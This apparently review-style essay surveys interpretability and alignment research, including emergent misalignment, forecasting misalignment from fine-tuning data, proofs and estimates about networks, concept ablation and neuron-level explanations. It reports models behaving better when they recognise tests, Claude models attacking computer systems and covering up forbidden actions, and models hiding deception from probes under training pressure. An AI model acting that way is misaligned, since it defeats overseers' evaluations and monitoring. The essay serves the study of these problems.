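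Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account. They measured how far the original model's activations for 822 user prompts were from its average activation for the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Telling a model to act evil produced no such pattern, so they argue that fine-tuning can't amount to a complete change of persona. They also found that the shared direction isn't universal. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Ablating the insecure-code direction in the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

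These results are strong evidence against a single direction that explains every case. They are weaker evidence against personas in general, because a model could learn to adopt a persona only in certain contexts, as Dubiński and colleagues suggest. Distance also cannot explain why the insecure dataset makes the model misaligned and the secure one does not, because both contain the same user requests and every question is therefore equally far from both. A measure based on prompts can help predict where misalignment will appear, but predicting whether it will appear at all requires looking at the answers in the training data.

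Other explanations don't involve personas. Nadaf describes one by Minegishi and colleagues, in which strengthening one feature also strengthens others close to it in the activations. If the relevant structure comes from pre-training, one might expect the mix of pre-training data to affect how far misalignment spreads. In an artificial setting with simple tasks, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the mix made little difference for misalignment from an easy task. But such tasks may be too simple to involve anything like a character.

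### Forecasting the effect before training

A good explanation should let a developer predict the problem. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested this with over 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will noticeably increase one kind of failure. They scored forecasts by the chance that a randomly chosen case where the failure increased was assigned a higher probability than one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

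Leading language models that read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A more structured method reached 0.80 on stronger models and datasets that it hadn't seen. A language model rates how strongly the data push towards the failure in question and, separately, towards misbehaviour of any kind. A simple formula then combines these ratings with how common the failure is and how the target model behaved beforehand. The formula relies almost entirely on the second rating. That fits the persona account, which inspired this rating, but it would also fit any account in which bad data have broad effects.

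Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which are only a proxy for what a model does in conversation. When they used the ratings to remove suspicious examples from a real training set, models trained on the remaining examples usually did better on these questions, but an audit of the models' conversations found little benefit.

Forecasts for individual prompts are less accurate than one would expect from the correlation of −0.73. Li and colleagues calculated it for groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, using the best layer for each model, and both choices tend to strengthen the correlation. Zhang and colleagues used activations from before fine-tuning to predict scores for single questions, and their predictions explained 20 to 50% of the variation.

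### Replications that failed

Many groups have reproduced emergent misalignment, but it doesn't appear in every model. Nadaf cites a 2026 study by Schreiber and Goldstein that mostly failed to find it in open-weight models. Nadaf's own model didn't reproduce the well-known control result either. It gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the same code with a legitimate purpose. The explanation based on implied intentions predicts more misalignment when the code has no legitimate purpose.

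Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the basic effect with risky financial advice, but not all the claims that others had based on it. At first, a model they had misaligned and then re-aligned seemed to resist further bad training. This resistance disappeared when they made the good answers about as long as the bad ones. They also found no consistent link between misalignment and a sudden turn in the direction of training, which earlier work had described as a sign that misalignment was beginning.

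Some of these disagreements may come from measurement. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that the reported rate depends on the questions, the grading model and the thresholds. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets, measured eight kinds of behaviour separately, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. They also note that researchers have supported each explanation with different models, data and training methods, so nobody has yet tested the explanations against one another under the same conditions.

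## From 2022: using explanations to align and design networks

How complete an explanation has to be depends on what it is used for. OpenAI's researchers could suppress misalignment by subtracting one feature, without knowing the circuit behind it. A proof that a network is safe, however, has to cover everything the network might do.

### Proofs about one network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to derive proofs of networks' performance from explanations of how the networks work. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, a task simple enough that the researchers could check every input. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

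All the networks worked the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 41 and 40, then 41 gets about 77% of the attention and 40 gets nearly all the rest, so the network outputs 41.

A proof here consists of a program that calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights and a mathematical argument that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions. The longest runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. A much shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on certain inputs with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the inputs that mix them, so the program can skip the mixtures. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation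 and assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with up to three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the network separately | 2 million | 70.2% |

Better understanding improved the guarantee without requiring more computation. The last proof in the table uses the fact that some components hardly vary with certain inputs, and without this fact it guarantees only 34.9%. These guarantees hold with certainty for one particular set of weights, unlike the statistical bounds based on short descriptions, and the method works for any input distribution that someone can specify.

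The obstacle is the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. In these networks, the main pattern in the attention scores is about 620 times stronger than the next, so "attend to larger numbers" describes the scores almost perfectly. But when Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the tables of weights that produce the scores, and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, the guarantee became useless, although the actual errors were small. For example, 10,000 unrelated errors of size 0.01 typically add up to about 1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless it can show why the errors don't all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't. These networks had only one layer, and in deeper networks the errors can grow with every layer.

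### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded this work, now aims for good estimates instead of proofs. Its *Competing with sampling* explains why with an example. Suppose a detector classifies an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding one catastrophe by running the model would take about $10^{18}$ runs. If the structure of the model shows that the conditions are independent, about three million runs are enough to estimate each probability, and multiplying them gives $10^{-18}$.

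ARC doesn't expect people to understand such explanations. An explanation might be as large and unreadable as the network, as long as an algorithm can use it. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not defined formally. The idea is that it never assumes untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic method would change its estimate only for those 100 inputs and keep 0 for the rest until it had an explanation for a different value. This caution matters if a model might behave well on every input that anyone tries but badly on others.

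For networks with random weights, ARC has a method that works. The input to a neuron is a sum of many small contributions, so it roughly follows a bell curve. If its mean is $\mu$ and its standard deviation is $\sigma$, the average output of a neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero is

$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the area to its left. With $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, this is 0.399. Getting an error of around 0.001 by sampling would take about 340,000 samples. Later layers are harder, because their neurons are correlated and the bell curve fits less well. ARC's method carries a list of corrections for this, called cumulants, from layer to layer.

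The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports the results from May 2026. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also sometimes estimate probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect, with an error below 30%. However, it often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had optimised the code for real hardware.

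Depth is a problem for ARC's type of method. In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd ran an open competition to estimate the outputs of random networks with 32 layers. The first phase closed in August, and *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by a participant, jamesrahenry (2026), summarised the published entries. The best of them ran the networks on carefully chosen inputs. One team cut the error of ARC's type of method by 77%, but the error was still 7.94 times that of good sampling on the same networks. The team had more success using a calculated estimate for layer 9 to correct the sampled result, which lowered the final error by 17.6%. These results don't contradict ARC's theorem, which guarantees an advantage only when a network is wide enough for its depth, but they show that the method needs much improvement even for untrained networks.

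Training makes the problem harder because it creates the kind of structure that the method ignores. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that, on small trained language models, methods that used the weights beat naive sampling but not more sophisticated sampling. ARC hopes to record structure as training adds it and pass this record to the estimator. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) conjectures that, given such information, a mechanistic method can match any other.

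Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says it is very likely that every behaviour of a network has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. If ARC succeeds, developers could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe that has never occurred in testing.

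### Redirecting a search

If a network contains a search, another option is to change what it searches for, as John Wentworth proposed in 2022 in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Developers would find the network's search process and its internal concept of what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, then set that concept as the search's target. In an ordinary route planner, this is as easy as entering a new destination. Developers could then set the mesa-objective themselves instead of hoping that training selects the right one.

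The proposal assumes that the network has a suitable concept and a general-purpose search whose target can be replaced. None of the planners that researchers have analysed clearly has such a search. The weights that carry out the Sokoban network's search also fix its goal, the maze agent has a partly movable target but no known search, and nobody has found a replaceable objective in the chess network. Researchers replaced the rhyme word that Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned, but writing one line doesn't require a general-purpose search.

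These networks are narrow or fairly weak, and Wentworth expects general search in more capable systems. In the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he argued that people must have something like it, since they can work out how to do almost any task. AI agents that follow written instructions are similar in this way. A prompt can give such a system a new task, but developers can't infer from this which activations to change to fix its goal permanently.

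Rohin Shah, who had studied goal misgeneralisation, replied that a system may rule out most plans before the search, using heuristics to select the ten or million plans it compares. If training has tuned these heuristics to the old goal, the system will still compare plans that suit that goal after its target is changed. Another commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, whose rules for judging positions and tables of solved endgames would be of little use if the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible instead of winning.

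Wentworth answered that a general search can produce its own heuristics by ignoring some constraints. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful guide to any destination. Shah accepted that a network could work like this, but still expected networks to rely less on search and more on heuristics. The evidence so far supports Shah's view, since the known mechanisms in the chess and Sokoban networks are each closely adapted to one game and one aim.

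Even if researchers could replace a network's target perfectly, they would still have to choose the new one. Wentworth doubts that the method is safe enough for a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* adds that a network may have concepts for what people care about, but these could be very fuzzy. A powerful search might then find outcomes that fit the network's concept but not what people meant by it.

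### Networks that are easier to explain

Developers could also avoid some of the difficulty by training networks that are simpler inside. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. They kept all the weights at first and then gradually fewer, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest networks. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

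They tested the networks on 20 simple choices between two possible next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still gave good answers when they froze everything else at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance.

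The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records which kind it is. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its kind.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among ten. The network did fail on long nested lists, and ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also made the sparse network err, as its circuit implied.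 The explanation thus predicted errors on unfamiliar inputs, which accuracy on familiar inputs could not have done.

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable ordinary ones, both to train and to run. Keeping fewer weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network wider without increasing the number of non-zero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They studied three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and chose them because they seemed simple. On more complex tasks, the networks still spread concepts over several neurons.

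*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and tries to explain single weights. It reports success for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers, a far larger fraction than in an ordinary network.

Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build leading models as sparse networks. They suggest using sparse networks to study ordinary ones. To test this, they trained a sparse network together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an ordinary network and back. When they edited the sparse network's activations for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary network became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect. A sparse copy that covered only one important area, such as deception, might be feasible even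 for a large model.

Designers can also build an algorithm they already understand into a network layer, such as the least-squares solver in MesaNet, but this explains only that layer's part of the computation.

### Removing concepts during training

Changing how a network generalises may take much less understanding than any of this. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) identified directions in a model's activations that represent unwanted concepts, then ablated them during fine-tuning, whereas Soligo and colleagues ablated theirs afterwards. If the activations are (3, 4) and the first number represents the unwanted concept, later layers receive (0, 4). Relying on the first number then no longer lowers the loss, so the network has to learn a solution that uses other concepts.

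The training data stay the same, unlike in patterning. This is useful when developers can't find or write examples that would correct the problem. For instance, if a model behaves well whenever it is being tested, developers have no bad behaviour to correct.

When Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code in this way, it gave about a tenth as many misaligned answers and performed no worse on the training task. This is a better result than Nadaf's, whose model lost its misalignment but also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data. The method can also stop a model from relying on a misleading cue present in every training example, even though the data alone do not favour the intended rule over the cue.

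The method doesn't always work. In an earlier version of the work, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt et al., 2025), it completely removed a model's reliance on gender in one task. In another task, where each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions and the model had to learn which one to answer, it succeeded in 10 of 16 cases. The method also requires someone to recognise the unwanted concept beforehand, so it can't prevent kinds of misgeneralisation that nobody has thought of.

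### Training against a measurement

There is a general objection to using internal measurements in training, which is that they may stop measuring what they did before. Suppose developers have a probe $p$ that detects deception and they train a model to minimise

$$L(\theta) + c\,p(h)$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss and $c$ sets the size of the penalty. The model can lower the second term by deceiving less, or by representing deception in a way that the probe doesn't detect. Gradient descent will tend towards whichever change is easier. If it is the second, the developers end up with a deceptive model and a probe that shows nothing wrong.

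Concept ablation avoids part of this problem because it doesn't reward the model for a low reading. But if the unwanted concept helps to fit the data, the ordinary loss still rewards any other way of representing it. The tenfold reduction in misalignment suggests that the model didn't build much of a substitute representation during a short fine-tuning run. It is weak evidence about long training, which gives a model far more opportunity to build one.

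The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to develop measurements that stay accurate whatever network training produces. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* argues that inspecting the finished weights can't be enough in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. Studying a network's weights would be hopeless if they were scrambled like this. ARC therefore wants to follow the whole of training and record each new structure as it appears. Gradient descent may never produce anything so well hidden, but nobody has ruled it out. ARC doesn't yet have a full solution for even one non-trivial example.

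A simpler precaution is to keep some measurements out of training and use them only as checks. This removes the direct pressure from gradient descent. Some pressure remains if developers discard every model that fails a check and train another, because they will eventually select one that passes, even if it still has the problem. But choosing among a few dozen finished models is much weaker optimisation than adjusting billions of weights at every step, so a check used sparingly should stay informative for longer.

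## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over whether large networks can be fully explained

Mechanistic interpretability began with the aim of reverse engineering whole networks, much like turning a compiled program back into readable source code. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues hoped that this would explain known safety problems and perhaps reveal those of future models in advance (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). By the end of 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both moved away from trying to reverse engineer whole networks, while other researchers argued that this goal was closer than most people believed.

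### Working on present problems

Neel Nanda, who had reverse engineered the modular addition network, leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had stopped pursuing complete explanations. They were disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own. Sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's activations with persistent error, and backup components make the results of interventions hard to interpret. Modern models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools repeatedly, so an explanation of a single forward pass covers only a small part of what they do.

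Their main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but only because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that represented this recognition, and sparse autoencoders did no better. When they subtracted the direction, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This showed that the original result was wrong, without the researchers needing to know how the model recognises a test. The 8% isn't a precise measure of how the model behaves outside tests, because the subtraction removed only part of the effect.

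The team now judges its methods by proxy tasks, measurable problems on current models that stand in for the real goal. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reproduce activations, but learned little about whether the autoencoders were useful. It learned more from testing a prediction that probes built from a few autoencoder features would work better than ordinary probes on out-of-distribution inputs. They mostly did not. But proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that reacts only to explicit thoughts about lying could pass a test made of such thoughts and miss strategic deception.

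Nanda, Engels and colleagues want some ambitious work to continue, and call it one bet among several. But they think an additional researcher will usually achieve more with proxy tasks, especially if human-level AI may be only a few years away.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The team now prioritises research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Another reason is that Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

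According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activations into text is going better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with two copies of a language model. One copy turns a list of activations into a description, and the other tries to recover the activations from the description alone. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so. But training rewards descriptions that let the second copy recover the activations, whether or not they are true, so the researchers check their findings by other methods. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor models in production, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main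 defence.

### A physics of training

Some theorists want to explain the training process instead of taking apart its products. Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that a mathematical theory of this kind is emerging, and called it learning mechanics. They give five lines of evidence:

- Theorists can solve some simplified systems exactly, including deep linear networks.
- Taking a quantity such as a network's width to infinity simplifies the mathematics but preserves important effects, such as the difference between lazy and rich training.
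- Simple laws describe overall quantities such as test loss and the curvature of the loss.
- Theorists can separate the effects of many training settings, which lets developers tune a small model and transfer the settings to a large one.
- Different networks often develop similar inductive biases and internal representations.

One of the laws, the edge of stability, relates curvature to the step size $\eta$. If the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}Sw^2$, where $S$ is the curvature, one step of gradient descent gives

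$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta S)\,w$$

With a step size of 0.02 and a curvature of 90, each step multiplies $w$ by −0.8, so $w$ shrinks towards the minimum. With a curvature of 110, each step multiplies $w$ by −1.2 and overshoots by more than the last. The boundary is at $S = 2/\eta$, which is 100 here. In a real network the curvature changes during training. When gradient descent uses all the training data at every step, the largest curvature typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays there while the loss continues to fall. One can therefore predict how sharp the solution will be from the step size, without knowing anything about the learned algorithm.

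Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to help the other. Statistical physics predicts the properties of large collections of particles without following each one, and they want a theory of networks at a similar level. They answer the objection that networks are too complicated for this by pointing out that researchers know the equation for every training step and can record every weight and activation, whereas in many other complex systems they have to infer the equations from observations. They largely accept another objection, that theory currently makes little difference to how people build networks, but note that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, already help developers decide how to use their computing budget.

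These are good reasons to expect a theory of typical behaviour, but alignment also depends on what particular networks do. A theory of averages might predict what share of bracket networks learn each rule, but not which rule a given network has learned. Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of the average case to guarantees about the worst case, so even a successful theory might not rule out rare, dangerous behaviour.

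### Reading every neuron

The main reason to keep trying for a complete explanation is that partial tools can't rule out what they don't cover. A probe for deception detects only the kind of deception its makers thought of, and attribution graphs that show nothing dangerous are only weak evidence of safety. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire also thinks the whole network may be easier to understand than selected parts. In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata compares the work to a crossword, in which each answer limits the others. He also suspects that "deception" is made up of smaller mechanisms that matter for alignment, and that researchers will find them only by looking at the network itself.

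In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable on their own. Many researchers had stopped studying single neurons because some respond to things that seem unrelated. The leading explanation, which Cammarata had helped establish, was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so researchers need a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to separate them. The best-known example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects pointed shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

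Cammarata estimates that, when positive and negative activations are counted separately, about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In 2023, his project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Comparing these figures exaggerates the progress because they come from different models. When he returned to GPT-2 XL with newer tools, he found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. This is still a large improvement on 1.7%, but some of it may come from a looser standard for what counts as one meaning.

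The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more rigorous. It used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in a model with 35 billion weights. Using only a description, another model could distinguish texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also made it possible to write new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This second result is more impressive, because random texts are easy to rule out. In another test, setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations to zero on every pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. But loss is an average, so removing these activations could eliminate a behaviour that occurs once in a million prompts without noticeably raising the loss.

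Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model helps produce the name "John" from inputs that have little in common, some about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and others about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

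A model's predictions may be hard to explain even if every neuron is easy to describe. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons grew about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction therefore takes more neurons as models grow.

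Nanda called Cammarata's essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, and thinks its definition of a single meaning is too loose. He also worries that neurons that look harmless individually could be harmful together. A neuron for pointed objects, for example, might form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a small model by today's standards, form about 47 billion pairs, and larger groups are far more numerous. This objection is serious because a complete explanation was supposed to be useful mainly for ruling things out, and a description of every neuron can't do that without an account of how the neurons work together.

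### Finding an algorithm that isn't there

An explanation can also fit a network and still be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how teams mapped the features of the same model and got different results. A deeper problem is that a flexible enough method can find almost any algorithm in almost any network.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a precise definition of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network, $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm and $\tau$ a translation from states of the network to states of the algorithm. For every allowed intervention $i$ on the network, there must be a matching intervention $\omega(i)$ on the algorithm such that

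$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Changing the network and translating the result must give the same answer as making the matching change to the algorithm and running it. Activation patching tests this for one change at a time.

How much this establishes depends on which translations we allow, as a variation on one of their examples shows. The task is to look at two pairs of shapes and answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair and compares the results. Now consider a system that checks the first pair and stores the result as $D_1$, but looks up the answer, $D_2$, in a table of all combinations of the four shapes. It never checks the second pair separately. A researcher can still "find" this check by defining it as whether $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree:

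| First pair | Second pair | $D_1$ | $D_2$ (answer) | Do $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | yes | yes | yes |
| same | different | yes | no | no |
| different | same | no | no | yes |
| different | different | no | yes | no |

The last column is "yes" exactly when the second pair matches, but that follows from the researcher's definition. An intervention should reveal this. In the obvious algorithm, reversing the result of the first check reverses the answer, whereas in this system overwriting $D_1$ leaves the answer unchanged because the answer comes from the table. But if we allow complicated interventions, the researcher can define "reversing the first check" as changing $D_1$ and rewriting the table, and then the system fits the obvious algorithm perfectly.

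Similarly, if the activations of a network's layer contain enough information to recover the input, an unrestricted translation can calculate any step of any algorithm from them, even if the network has random weights. The proof that every transformer "does gradient descent" was uninformative for a similar reason.

Researchers usually deal with this by allowing only simple translations. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned a task like the one with the pairs. No grouping of its neurons matched the obvious algorithm, but the steps appeared once the researchers rotated the activations, or described them along different directions. This is better evidence, because a rotation can't compare two shapes by itself. But some small recurrent networks that repeat sequences store information in a code that no rotation can separate into its parts. No one has found such a code for a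 step of an algorithm in a large language model, though most studies have looked only for simple ones. A rule strict enough to exclude imaginary algorithms may therefore also miss real ones.

A better test is whether the explanation predicts behaviour on new inputs. Suppose the table covers only circles and squares, and someone shows the system triangles. The obvious algorithm would still give the right answer, but the table has no entry for triangles, so the false explanation fails. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue for linking generalisation and prediction to questions about which algorithm a system carries out. The explanation of how a sparse network counts brackets passed this kind of test by correctly predicting errors on long lists.

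Prediction can also be a reason to prefer a simple explanation that is slightly inaccurate. If a network makes one mistake, researchers can always write a more complicated algorithm that reproduces it. That algorithm will fit the known cases better, but it may be no better at predicting new ones.

Some ambiguity will remain, since perfect versions of the clock and pizza algorithms give the same answer to every sum. This hardly matters for safety if two explanations predict the same output for every input the system will ever receive. But a large model can receive far more inputs than researchers can test, so they must choose which new ones to try.

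### Whether there is something to understand

Nobody has proved that a network which generalises must have a structure that people can understand. The bound based on short descriptions shows that compressible networks generalise, but it doesn't show the converse, and even a short description can be unreadable. Someone could compress an image classifier to 8,000 bits without learning what any of the bits mean. For a large language model, even the shortest accurate description may be enormous, because language reflects so many separate facts about the world.

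The successes so far are also a biased sample. Researchers chose modular addition and bracket matching partly because they already knew algorithms for them. Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, has said that much of what is inside networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", as Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* reports. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2024 that, for fundamental reasons, he didn't expect anyone ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks. In the same remarks, which Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* quotes, he hoped instead to break the process by which an AI system reaches its answers into parts people can interpret.

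The neuron studies are evidence against the most pessimistic view, because neurons in a large model could have proved impossible to describe. Researchers still know little about how neurons combine, and uninterpretable structure would be hardest to notice in those combinations.
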